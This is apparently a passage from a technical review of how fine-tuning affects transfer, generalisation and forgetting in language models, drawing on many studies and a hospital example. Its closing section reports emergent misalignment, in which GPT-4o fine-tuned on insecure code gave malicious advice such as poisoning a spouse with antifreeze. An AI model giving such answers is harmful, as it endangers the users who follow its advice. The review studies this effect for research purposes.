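With 500 rules, more varied strings raised accuracy from almost nothing to 62%. Models that had only 200 rules failed however varied their strings were. Even in this tiny setting, there is no single threshold for the number of tasks a model needs, because it depends on how varied the inputs are.

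### Number, spread and repetition

Later work has confirmed the general pattern. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that as training tasks became more diverse, models consistently switched from memorising those tasks to using a general method. This held both for models that predict draws from urns and for models that infer linear rules from examples. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) studied small transformers trained on invented sequences, such as rolls of biased dice. The internal representations that let a model handle unfamiliar tasks appeared only when the training tasks were diverse enough.

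The cause is less certain than the 2024 papers suggest. The total amount of data was fixed, so adding rules left fewer examples of each. Models trained on few rules may have failed because they saw too few rules, or because they saw each rule so often that memorising it was the easiest way to do well. If repetition was the cause, adding tasks while keeping the same number of examples of each may help less than it did in the string experiments.

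*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the number of training tasks from how widely they are spread. The models had to infer a linear rule from up to 50 examples in the prompt. Each rule is a direction in a ten-dimensional space, so the possible rules form a sphere. The researchers trained models only on rules within a certain angle of one fixed direction and tested them on rules further away.

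When that angle was below about 120 degrees, the models did well only on the part of the sphere they had trained on. At larger angles, they did about equally well everywhere, including on rules that pointed almost the opposite way. With noise in the examples, this change happened at about 135 degrees.

In ten dimensions, most directions are close to 90 degrees from any given one, so the rules within 120 degrees make up about 94% of the sphere. The models therefore needed to train on most of the space before they could handle all of it well, which makes the result less impressive than it sounds. However, models trained on rules within 45 degrees, which is less than 1% of the sphere, already did better on distant rules than a learner that picks the nearest familiar rule.

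The result also shows that trained models can fall far short of the theory. Even a narrow region contains rules that together span all ten dimensions, so training on one would be enough for the simplified one-layer model that Kwon and colleagues analysed, which succeeds on anything in the span of its training rules. The ten-layer transformers needed training rules from a much wider region.

Across 480 models, Goddard and colleagues found that models needed training rules that were both numerous and varied to handle a wide range of new ones. Models trained on too few rules memorised them, while those trained on many rules from a narrow region could handle new rules only from that region. When the prompt contained only a few examples, however, the narrowly trained models beat ordinary regression on familiar rules, so a hospital that only ever needs two tasks might reasonably prefer a specialised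 model.

Similar string experiments have also been run on models with ordinary pretraining. Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, could already replace strings, so Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on the harder task of replacing a word and then encrypting the replacement by shifting each letter along the alphabet. With few instructions in the training set, the model learned only when to leave a sentence unchanged, but with more it learned the full procedure.

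In *Only-IF* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024), the same researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B, another pretrained model, to apply algebraic identities such as a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b) inside long expressions. Every training set had 50,000 examples, and the model got better at applying identities it had not trained on as the examples covered more identities.

They also tested a specialist model, which had to apply a fixed set of identities to more complicated expressions than those in its training data. Replacing some of that data with examples of other identities improved its accuracy up to a point, but replacing more reduced it. When the number of training examples is fixed, each one that adds variety replaces one that covers the identities the specialist has to apply.

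### Adding new cities to a shared map

In the string experiments, the model faces a new task. A related problem arises when a model knows the tasks but has to learn a new fact. Suppose a drug comes on the market after the hospital's model has learned to list drugs, group them by use and flag interactions. If the hospital trains the model to do one of these tasks with the new drug, can the model then do the others with it?

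Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, studied a geometric version of this. The world consists of 5,075 real cities on a flat map, and each city has a random number as its name. The model, a small six-layer transformer, never sees the coordinates. It sees only questions and answers, such as dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769, which gives the distance between two cities. There are six other tasks:

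- the angle that three cities form
- the area of a triangle
- the perimeter of a shape
- the compass direction from one city to another
- whether a city lies inside a shape
- whether two line segments cross

After training on a million examples of each task, the model had formed something like a map, from which Park could recover the coordinates of cities with a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to predict a known quantity from a model's internal activations. The tasks also helped each other. Models trained only to tell whether segments between cities cross never learned to do it, but models trained on that task together with any one of the others did. This is a fairly clear case of concept sharing, since a model that already represents where cities are has much less to learn in order to tell whether lines between them cross.

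Training on several tasks also made different models represent the cities more similarly. Park measured this with centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, one makes a table with an entry for every pair of cities, which is the inner product of their internal representations and so measures how alike the model represents them. After centring both tables so that their averages are zero, one computes

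> CKA = (sum of the products of matching entries) ÷ (size of table 1 × size of table 2)

where the size of a table is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 if the two tables are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. The names and positions of individual neurons don't affect it. If one model's map is a rotated or enlarged copy of another's, the CKA is still 1.

CKA was as low as 0.48 between models trained on different single tasks, and models trained on distances were the least like the rest. It was always above 0.84 between models trained on two tasks each, even when they shared no task. One explanation is that fewer representations work for several tasks than for one, so models trained on more tasks end up with similar representations.

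A model trained on all seven tasks therefore seems well placed to learn about new cities. Park invented 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean and named the group Atlantis. Park fine-tuned the model on 100,000 examples of a single task, each involving at least one Atlantis city, plus a smaller set of older examples to keep the model from forgetting, then tested whether it could use Atlantis cities in the other tasks. A score of 0 meant no improvement over the model before fine-tuning, and 1 meant the model handled Atlantis cities as well as ordinary ones.

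The model could apply what it learned about Atlantis through angles to all the other tasks to a significant degree. When it learned about Atlantis through distances, it could give distances to Atlantis cities but could not use those cities in any other task.

The data contained enough information to locate Atlantis, so a lack of information can't explain the failure. On a flat map, distances to three known cities that aren't on one line are enough to fix a location, and the data contained at least 1,000 distances per Atlantis city on average. The experiment is therefore a stricter test than the hospital's case, where questions about how to spell a new drug's name contain no information about its interactions.

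Park then fine-tuned the model on all 21 possible pairs of tasks. One would expect a pair to do as well on any test as the better of its two tasks alone. For example, if angle training gives a score of 0.6 on compass directions and distance training gives 0, the two together should give about 0.6. Pairs without distance did roughly as well as expected. The pairs that clearly fell short all included distance, so adding the distance data made the model worse even though the data was correct and consistent.

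The internal representations suggest why. Park fitted a linear probe on ordinary cities and used it to locate Atlantis. After training on pairs that included distance, the probe's location errors were nearly ten times as large as after training on other pairs. The model had stored the new cities in a form that the probe could not decode. A model that had Atlantis in its pretraining data placed those cities as accurately as any others, so the location itself was not the problem. Distance did the same harm in a model with about four times as many parameters, so a simple lack of capacity is probably not the cause.

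Transfer in the joint model was also weakly correlated with CKA. New cities tended to carry over better between two tasks when the separate models Park trained on each had more similar representations. Park stresses that this is only a correlation, and the experiment doesn't show that raising a task's CKA would improve transfer. Park calls tasks with low CKA "divergent", and distance was the only divergent task in this world. Adding distance data was a controlled change, so the harm it did here is well established. The idea that divergent tasks do such harm in general is a hypothesis based on this one example.

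The experiment shows that even when a model uses one shared map to answer every kind of question, further training on one kind can bypass that map. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network, makes whatever changes reduce the error on the training examples. If it can reduce the error on distances by changing connections that only the distance task uses, it need not put the new city on the shared map. Park proposes an explanation along these lines but hasn't identified the mechanism.

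This matters for the theorems about shared representations, in which the learner freezes the representation before it learns the new task. It also complicates the hope that fine-tuning on one task will help with another because the two share concepts. Evidence that two tasks use the same representation of warfarin would not show that training on one improves the other.

*Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) reached a compatible result in a different artificial world. As the number of pretraining tasks grew, probes generally got better at recovering mathematical properties that the training had left out. Transfer to another task was less consistent. It depended on which tasks the model had learned together, and the benefit of pretraining also varied with the fine-tuning learning rate. Adding tasks again meant less practice on each, and the experiment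 controlled for this in only one case.

### What pretraining must contain before reinforcement learning works

The string and city experiments both trained models on correct answers. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) instead studied reinforcement learning, and asked what a model must already have seen for it to work. (This is a different Zhang from the one behind the string experiments.) They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic stories.

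A program generated each problem as a network of quantities, then worded it for one of several settings. In the zoo setting, the model might be given the number of lions, told that there are twice as many elephants, and asked for the total. In the school setting, the same arithmetic might be about high schools and primary schools. The program controlled the number of arithmetic operations, so the researchers could change difficulty and setting independently.

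In the main experiment, pretraining consisted almost entirely of zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations. School problems made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the data and were all of the simplest kind, with two operations. Every model then went through the same reinforcement learning on about 200,000 problems of all difficulties.

The researchers gave each model 128 attempts at every school problem and counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt got the answer and every intermediate step right. When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning barely improved the models' results on them. At 1%, the models made large gains, even on problems with 20 operations, although the school problems in pretraining had only two.

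The likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that a model sometimes produces. If every attempt at a school problem fails, all the attempts get the same reward, so training can't favour one over another. Consistent with this, rewards during training stayed flat for the models with minimal exposure and rose for the others.

The experiment shows how much pretraining exposure makes a setting learnable once reinforcement learning on it begins. Because half of the reinforcement learning problems were school problems, the experiment doesn't show whether a little pretraining lets skills transfer to a setting left out of reinforcement learning.

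Two experiments in the paper's appendix come closer to testing that. In both, the researchers kept the pretraining data fixed and varied the share of school problems in reinforcement learning, down to zero. The table shows both alongside the main experiment.

| School problems in pretraining | School share of reinforcement learning | Result on school problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0% or 0.1%, two operations only | 50% | Almost no gain |
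| 1%, two operations only | 50% | Large gains, up to 20 operations |
| 1%, two operations only | 0% or 1% | Little transfer |
| 1%, two operations only | 10% | Over 76 points higher than with little or no school data |
| 0.1%, 2 to 20 operations | 0% | Substantial transfer |

When simple school problems made up 1% of the pretraining problems, which had been enough in the main experiment, reinforcement learning on zoo problems alone barely helped with school problems. The model had learned to do long calculations about zoos and short ones about schools, but reinforcement learning on zoo problems did not teach it to combine these skills. With 10% school problems in pretraining, the model learned to combine them quickly. Raising the share further brought progressively smaller gains.

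The most favourable result for transfer is in the last row of the table. The models in that row had seen a tenth as much school text in pretraining, but it included problems of every length. Reinforcement learning on zoo problems alone then improved their school results considerably. The content of the school text seems to have mattered more than the amount.

Even this model had seen some school problems in pretraining, however. They made up a tenth of a per cent of the corpus, or 10 million tokens. No problem was longer than 2,048 tokens, so the corpus held at least 4,800 worked school problems, many of them long. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model something general about arithmetic stories, or it may have made a weak existing ability more reliable. Long school problems count as new under this report's definition because they were absent from the training after pretraining,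 although the pretraining corpus contained a small proportion of them.

Moving from zoos to schools is also closer to a change of domain than a change of task, because the vocabulary changes but the calculation doesn't. Asking the hospital's summariser to summarise a lease is a similar change. The pharmacist's request instead calls for a different operation with the same vocabulary, so these results are only indirect evidence about it. They suggest that a model can learn a skill and a subject without being able to combine them.

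Another experiment in the same paper varied the difficulty of the problems but kept the settings familiar. The researchers pretrained models on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths. On problems of familiar length, reinforcement learning made the first attempt more reliable but didn't increase the number of problems the model could solve within 128 attempts. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations did let the model solve problems it couldn't solve before, including some with 15 to 20 operations, of which it had previously solved almost none. Training on much easier or much harder problems had little effect. Longer problems combine known operations in new arrangements, and Abedsoltan and colleagues' theorem also gives the most reason for optimism about this kind of new task.

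### From small models to large ones

The thresholds in these experiments depend on the setup, so they aren't suitable for planning a real model. The number of rules needed for string editing changed with the variety of the strings, and Goddard and colleagues' models switched at a different point when the examples contained noise. The 1% figure is just as specific to its experiment. For the arithmetic models, 1% of pretraining was 100 million tokens, but for a corpus the size of the one behind the largest *K2-Horizon* model, it would be 151 billion. We can't tell from the experiment whether the share or the number of tokens matters.

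Small models trained from scratch also start with no knowledge, while a large pretrained model already has many concepts and procedures. A hospital probably doesn't need hundreds of fine-tuning tasks to teach a pretrained model to follow instructions. It might still need many to teach a procedure that is rare in pretraining, as with the encryption task for Llama 2. The invented tasks are also precisely defined. A researcher can list every possible editing rule and measure the angle between two linear rules, but nobody can do this for clinical tasks, so deciding whether a set of them has "wide coverage" is a matter of judgement.

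Experiments in artificial worlds are much better at showing that something can happen than at showing how often it happens. Park's model had the tasks, the shared map and enough information to place the new cities, and it still failed to use them. Having those three things is therefore not enough to prove that a large model must transfer knowledge. Whether large models often fail in this way still has to be tested. Park tested one larger model, with four times the parameters, but a 7-billion-parameter model is thousands of times larger.

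In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch. The midtraining data were worked solutions to logic puzzles, and reinforcement learning used new combinations of the same operations. Pretraining, midtraining and reinforcement learning usually come one after another. The researchers found it better to mix the midtraining data into the last part of pretraining and keep some of it during reinforcement learning. The best mixed models did better on the final puzzles, including puzzles larger than any in midtraining or reinforcement learning.

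They then tried the idea on a 0.76-billion-parameter model with real web text, mathematics and code, using reinforcement learning on mathematics. The advantage was no longer clear. Mixing in more midtraining data left accuracy in mathematics about the same and helped the model retain what it had learned earlier, but lowered accuracy in coding.

Testing the models only at that point would have missed part of the benefit. In the puzzle world, the model trained in separate stages was ahead before reinforcement learning on the puzzles within the midtraining size range, but the best mixed models overtook it afterwards. Something similar happened with the real data. When Song and colleagues gave all the mathematical models the same further training on coding, those trained on mixed data started with lower coding accuracy than the conventionally trained model but finished with higher accuracy.

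## Fine-tuning a model on one task and testing it on others

To measure how often transfer fails in the pretrained models that people adapt in practice, researchers fine-tune copies of a base model, each on a different task, and test every copy on every task. The scores form a transfer matrix, with one row for each training task and one column for each test task. Researchers also build these matrices for reinforcement learning, but the ones below all come from supervised fine-tuning.

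### Reading a matrix row by row

Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, on nine datasets, using 10,000 examples from each. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. A larger model judged whether each answer was right. The table below shows some of their results, as the percentage of answers judged correct.

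| Fine-tuned on | Maths word problems | Code | Flipkart product reviews | Amazon product reviews | IMDB film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 9.8 | 21.6 | 63.6 | 31.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths word problems | 45.0 | 20.5 | 46.1 | 21.6 | 49.7 |
| Code | 19.2 | 29.4 | 70.9 | 28.1 | 51.2 |
| Sentence inference | 9.3 | 20.6 | 5.9 | 37.7 | 53.5 |
| Flipkart reviews | 14.6 | 21.8 | 92.7 | 38.7 | 77.2 |
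| Amazon reviews | 13.0 | 22.5 | 40.0 | 61.3 | 69.1 |
| IMDB reviews | 12.8 | 22.2 | 85.6 | 31.4 | 91.5 |

The top row, "score before", is the baseline for every other row. Training on maths raised the maths score by 35 points but lowered every other score in the table. Training on code raised the code score by 8 points and the maths score by 9. As a share of the gain from training directly on the target task, transfer was about 0.27 from code to maths and about −0.13 from maths to code. Transfer between two tasks can therefore be positive in one direction and negative in the other, which a single measure of how related they are would not show.

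All three review tasks involve identifying the writer's opinion, but transfer between them was very uneven. Training on Flipkart reviews gave 64% of the possible gain on film reviews. Training on Amazon reviews made the model much worse at Flipkart reviews, even though both cover products. One possible reason is that Amazon reviews have five labels (one to five stars), while Flipkart reviews have three.

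The oddest row is sentence inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or is neutral. Training on this task reduced the Flipkart score to 5.9%, far below guessing. "Neutral" is also a Flipkart label, given to about 5% of the reviews, so a model that answered "neutral" almost every time would score about this much. The high scores in the same column are less impressive than they look, because a model could score about 81% by always answering "positive". The model trained on film reviews scored only 4 points more than that.

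### Why topical similarity predicts so little

Krishna and colleagues conclude that properties such as answer length and label balance explain transfer better than topic does. They measured how similar their datasets were in style and meaning. The inference data was very similar to the maths training data, but training on the inference data didn't raise the maths score. Flipkart reviews were very unlike maths problems in style, but training on them raised the maths score by nearly 5 points.

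Their evidence about length comes mainly from comparing code with arithmetic. A model trained on short arithmetic questions gained only 4 points on the word problems, less than half as much as the model trained on code. The code answers are closer in length to worked solutions of word problems, while the arithmetic answers are much shorter. A model that has learned to answer briefly may stop before it finishes a problem with several steps. However, code and arithmetic differ in many other ways, and nobody varied length alone. Training on review labels also raised the maths score by 3 to 5 points, even though a label is only a word or two. Krishna and colleagues attribute this to better parsing of the problems' grammar, which is plausible but also untested.

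The evidence about labels is better, because the researchers changed the proportions of the labels within one dataset. When they raised the share of negative Flipkart reviews to about half, the model's score on film reviews fell from 77% to 58%, and it labelled too many of them negative. Negative Flipkart reviews tend to be longer than positive ones, so the model may have learned to treat length as a sign of a negative review. The same change seemed to help with detecting toxic text, but the paper gives the original Flipkart model's score on that task as 39.1 in one table and 49.1 in another. The improvement is either 11 points or 1, and the new score of about 50% is no better than guessing.

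The case for length and label balance rests on a few striking examples from one small model. Those examples are still a good reason not to choose training tasks by topic alone. A hospital that wants better warnings about drug interactions, for example, can't assume that the medical dataset with the most similar vocabulary will help most.

### From Llama 2 to the matrices of 2026

*Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier matrix that shows a more dramatic kind of failure. The team used Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest. Two of the five training tasks involved writing text (summarising articles and composing questions), and the other three involved choosing a label (sentiment, paraphrase and sentence inference).

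The researchers first tested each model on unfamiliar datasets for the task it had trained on. Compared with the base model, those trained to recognise paraphrases or judge inferences did better, those trained on sentiment did about as well, and those trained to write did worse. Models trained to choose labels scored almost zero when tested on writing tasks. When asked for a summary, they mostly produced a label, even though the prompt contained worked examples of summaries.

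Yang and colleagues also tried putting one or two worked examples into every training prompt. Models trained this way on writing tasks did better on unfamiliar datasets and on other tasks than models given ordinary fine-tuning, and one summariser beat the base model on a dataset of scientific peer reviews. Models trained this way on label tasks did no better on other label tasks, but the training did less damage to their writing. The researchers suggest that the examples let the model rely more on what it can already do, so training changes it less. The weights of the two kinds of writing model did move 7% and 20% less than in ordinary fine-tuning, though this is a correlation in a handful of models.

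In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) repeated the test on Llama 3 8B and on OLMo 1B at many points during its pretraining. In OLMo, training on label tasks lowered writing scores by 61.4% on average. Training on writing tasks changed label scores by 0.3%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Much of this asymmetry may come from the scoring. On label tasks, both teams took the permitted label that the model rated most probable as its answer, so a model could get full marks even if it would have written a paragraph instead. On writing tasks, they measured how much the model's text overlapped with a reference text, so a one-word answer scored almost nothing even if the model could still summarise. Sun and Dredze also point out that their base model was only guessing on the label tasks, so there was no performance to lose. Label tasks can also be scored strictly. In *Diagnosing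 Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) tested models that detect phishing emails and counted any answer that didn't begin with one of two permitted words as wrong.

The study closest to the pharmacist's problem is *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti, 2026), which tested 25 models on four tasks, all in materials science. In two of them, the model gives a number for an electrical property of a material, either its band gap or its dielectric constant. In the other two, it identifies the type of crystal or fills in a missing fact, such as a material's main properties.

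Training on either numerical task improved performance on the other. After Llama 3 70B was trained on band gaps, its typical error on dielectric constants fell from 14 to 10. Training directly on dielectric constants reduced it to 2.1, so training on band gaps gave about a third of the direct improvement. There was almost no transfer between the numerical tasks and the other two, even though all four concerned the same kinds of materials. Models trained on band gaps identified 13% to 35% of crystal types correctly, while base models identified 13% to 39%.

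Venugopal and colleagues suggest that the numerical tasks share a representation of how a compound's composition affects its properties. But base models made very large errors on dielectric constants, so the gain could also come simply from learning to avoid extreme answers, which practice on any numerical property may teach. A control task with numerical answers unrelated to materials would help decide between these explanations.

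The largest recent matrix covers 309 tasks. Chanda, Sureka and colleagues (2026), in *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen2-7B on one task each and compared how well the copies predicted the right answers to each other's examples. For two tasks A and B, their score is

> ½ × [average of log(P_A / P_B) on B's examples + average of log(P_B / P_A) on A's examples]

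where P_A is the probability that the model trained on A gives to the correct answer, and P_B is the same for the model trained on B. If the model trained on drug lists gives correct interaction warnings a probability of 0.02, and the model trained on interactions gives them 0.2, the first logarithm is about −2.3. A score near 0 means that each model does the other's task about as well as the specialist.

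This score avoids the need to judge written answers, but it measures something slightly different from transfer. It averages the two directions, so it could not show that code helps maths while maths harms code. It also leaves out the base model, so a low score could mean either that training on A made the model worse at B or that it simply failed to help. The matrix still seems useful. Training mixtures based on it came first in 32 of 36 comparisons with other ways of choosing data, and Chanda and colleagues had built it using only one of the three models in those comparisons.

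Recent studies disagree about how much fine-tuning harms other tasks. Venugopal and colleagues saw little forgetting. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 pairs of very different tasks, such as sentiment and translation, and found that training on one generally made the model worse at the other. Their methods may explain the difference. Li's group updated all the weights of models with at most 7 billion parameters, whereas Venugopal's used LoRA on the downloadable models, some of which were ten times as large. Even the largest models in these studies, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 70B, are much less capable than those of late 2026.

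*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* reports that unwanted behaviour learned from narrow fine-tuning spread readily to other domains within the same task but much less to other tasks.

### Four causes of failure

A low score on a new task can have at least four causes, which need different remedies. Suppose a note lists five drugs, two of which interact dangerously, and a pharmacist asks a hospital's model for a warning.

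| Cause | A typical wrong answer | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The knowledge was never there | Names the wrong pair, as the base model does | Give the base model worked examples, then train it briefly |
| Fine-tuning captured the output format | Lists only the two drugs that interact, with no warning | Read the answers, and show the desired format in the prompt |
| The model takes the prompt for a task it trained on | Lists all five drugs | Rephrase the prompt and add worked examples |
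| Fine-tuning overwrote the ability | Names the wrong pair, though the base model named the right one | Retrain briefly, and probe the internal state |

Missing knowledge is the hardest cause to establish, because a base model can fail for other reasons. Sun and Dredze found that extra pretraining sometimes improved a model in ways that appeared only after fine-tuning, so a test with a few examples in the prompt would have missed them. If the base model fails on interactions, the hospital should check how quickly the model learns them before concluding that it knows nothing about them.

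Yang and colleagues saw captured format when their models answered requests for summaries with labels. They offer two explanations. Training may have restricted the outputs to a few words, or the model may have treated the request as its old task, since all their prompts began with the same marker. To find out, they repeated the tests with prompts that began differently. The model trained on sentiment then started to produce summaries, so it had not lost the ability to write them. It still failed at composing questions, so the test can't rule out that training damaged that ability.

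Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023) developed the idea of mistaken task inference in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) cite that work in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* as part of the evidence that a different prompt can bring back abilities that fine-tuning seemed to remove.

The account by Xie and colleagues, in which a model infers the likely task from the prompt, helps explain how this could happen. In the earlier example, the interaction task started at 1%, and three worked examples were enough to make it the more likely task. If fine-tuning on drug lists cut the starting probability to one in a million, five equally strong examples would raise it to only 0.3%, and it would take nine to make interactions the more likely task. A few worked examples are therefore a useful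 test, but their failure doesn't show that the ability is gone. Such a low starting probability may be partly why Yang's fine-tuned models benefited so little from examples.

### A thin layer or lasting damage?

Researchers have also run experiments that test more directly whether fine-tuning overwrites abilities or only hides them. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argue in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning usually adds a thin layer, which they call a wrapper, over abilities that remain intact.

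In their main experiment, the researchers pretrained small models to count how often a given letter occurs in a string, then fine-tuned them to count the letter b in strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. A model could get these right by counting the a's and adding one, and the models appear to have done this when pretraining had included few questions about b. These models did well on strings that followed the pattern and badly on others. They also seemed to have lost the ability to count a's.

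Several tests showed that the old ability was still there. A linear probe could recover the number of a's from the model's activations. After gentle fine-tuning, removing 5 to 15 neurons made the model count a's again. With retraining, the fine-tuned models also recovered the ability faster than a comparison model that had not learned to count a's in pretraining, which took about 4,500 steps. They needed about 100 to 1,000 steps when b had been common in pretraining and about 3,000 when it had been rare.

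Jain and colleagues repeated the retraining test on models that write simple children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. One of these models and a comparison model that had never seen twists in pretraining both started out writing twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of training, the share was 56% for the first model and 31% for the comparison model. The comparison is needed because any model can learn a task with enough training, so only unusually fast learning suggests that some of the original ability survived fine-tuning.

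Luo and colleagues confirm this account for the early part of fine-tuning and show that it can fail later. They pretrained small models on an invented grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that lacked half the grammar's rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in their own output, but for a long time they could still interpret those rules when earlier text used them. This ability also declined, but only after orders of magnitude more training.

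The two changes seem to have different causes. The new data consistently pushes the model's output away from the missing rules, so the number of steps this takes is inversely proportional to the learning rate. The later loss of the underlying ability comes from random variation between training batches, which slowly moves the weights away from their old values, and the number of steps is inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. Raising the learning rate tenfold would therefore suppress the old behaviour ten times sooner but erase the ability a hundred times sooner. A penalty for moving away from the original weights could prevent the erasure without affecting the quick change in behaviour.

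Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. Within 100 steps, the model could no longer write French well, but it recovered immediately if French text was restored to the training data at that stage. Once its internal representation of French had begun to deteriorate, it relearned the language much more slowly. In two larger models that write code, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, these two stages were distinct only in some cases. The main experiments narrowed the training data without teaching anything new, so the timings may differ when a hospital teaches a model a new task.

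Li and colleagues add evidence of real interference between tasks. They estimated which internal components mattered most for each task by removing the key words from an input and measuring how the change affected the answer through each connection. The more of these components two tasks shared, the more training on one harmed the other. Freezing the shared components during training preserved part of the performance the model would otherwise have lost, so changes to those components probably caused some of the harm.

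That finding complicates the case for concept sharing. In the theorems, transfer comes from overlap between tasks, but in ordinary fine-tuning, training on one task can also damage another where the two overlap. The tasks in these pairs were very different, so the result doesn't show that overlap harms closely related clinical tasks.

Other studies measure forgetting without establishing whether the ability was hidden or erased. *Forget About It* (2025) trained models with 3 and 11 billion parameters on a sequence of tasks, and their performance on the first task steadily declined. The experiment looked only at outputs, so it couldn't distinguish between the two. *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024) fine-tuned a model on random labels to make it forget a task, then tested it on others. The loss in performance depended mostly on which task was tested, and much less on which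 task had the random labels. Commonsense reasoning held up better than tasks that test one specific skill. A hospital therefore can't predict the damage from its training data alone.

*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) treats forgetting as avoidable. It attributes the loss to drift in how the model handles its pretraining text, and reports that mixing in text the model had generated greatly reduced the problem, provided the model was large enough to hold both the old and new material. Most of those experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters.

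### Testing the hospital's model

Suppose the hospital's base model scores 40 on flagging drug interactions, and its score falls to 15 after fine-tuning on writing summaries and extracting drug names. The easiest way to investigate is to read some of the wrong answers. If most of them list every drug in the note, the model is probably extracting drug names instead of looking for interactions. If they name the right two drugs but lack a warning, the model can still identify the interaction and is losing points for the format of its answers.

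The hospital can then reword the request to look nothing like the fine-tuning prompts, and add five worked examples. It should give the base model the same prompt, because examples may help that model too. If the adapted model scores 48 and the base model 50, fine-tuning has removed little of the model's ability at this task, and the pharmacist may need only a better prompt. For the next round of training, the hospital could include worked examples in the prompts, as Yang and colleagues did.

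If the adapted model stays at 20 while the base model reaches 50, the hospital can fine-tune a copy of each on the same 50 labelled notes. If the adapted copy catches up quickly, its ability was probably only suppressed. If the gap lasts, the ability was probably overwritten, and the hospital would do better to go back to the base model and train it more gently. Going back is easy if the hospital used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged, so removing the added weights restores the base model exactly. If both copies score poorly and learn slowly, the base model probably lacked the knowledge, and changing the prompt won't supply it.

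For further evidence, the hospital could fit a probe to detect whether a note contains a dangerous combination of drugs. The probe might memorise that warfarin and aspirin are a bad pair, so the test notes should contain only pairs absent from the notes used to fit it. A failed probe doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. In Venugopal's study, probes predicted band gaps at least as well as the fine-tuned models' written answers did. For dielectric constants, however, the probes' errors were about three times as large, so the models could produce information that the probes failed to find.

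## Narrow fine-tuning that changes behaviour widely

In some experiments, researchers fine-tuned a model on one kind of material and its behaviour changed in unrelated conversations. These results contradict the belief that narrow training helps only with similar tasks, although the transfer matrices mostly fit that belief.

### Following instructions after training on poems

A base model continues text, so if a user asks for a tiramisu recipe, it may add a request for a cake recipe. Developers normally fix this with instruction tuning on a broad range of requests. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead fine-tuned copies of two base models on narrow data, with one kind of text per copy, then tested every copy on a general set of instructions. A language model compared the answers with those of another copy that had ordinary instruction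 tuning on about 1,000 varied examples. The table shows how often the narrowly trained copy won, where 50% would mean the two were equally good.

| Fine-tuned on | Examples | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Maths word problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
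| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

When Hewitt's group asked a model trained on poems how US states got their names, it answered in ordinary prose. Only the chess models failed to improve much, because they replied to almost everything with a chess game. The group suspects they did this because most games start with one of a few moves, which makes the beginning of an answer very predictable. Labels are just as predictable, which may be why Yang and colleagues' models trained on labels answered requests for summaries with labels.

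The base model could evidently write a recipe already, and training on poems made it do so on request. Given an instruction, the base version of Llama 2 assigned a higher probability to the right answer than to a good answer to some other instruction 80% of the time, slightly more often than the instruction-tuned version did. Hewitt and colleagues then skipped training and adjusted the base model's output with three handwritten rules, which made it end its answers sooner, repeat itself less, and use 15 particular words or symbols more or less often. This version won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as the best narrowly trained copy of Llama 2.

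### Insecure code and bad advice

In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a more alarming case in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests and answers whose code had security flaws. Nothing in the data marked the code as insecure. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). It told one user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins with antifreeze.

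The model gave such answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% on a larger set. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) adds that the sets had 8 and 48 questions and that Betley's group fixed the larger one in advance, so 5.9% is probably the fairer estimate. The original GPT-4o almost never answered this way. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, was affected less, and GPT-4o mini misbehaved only when the researchers asked it to answer in code.

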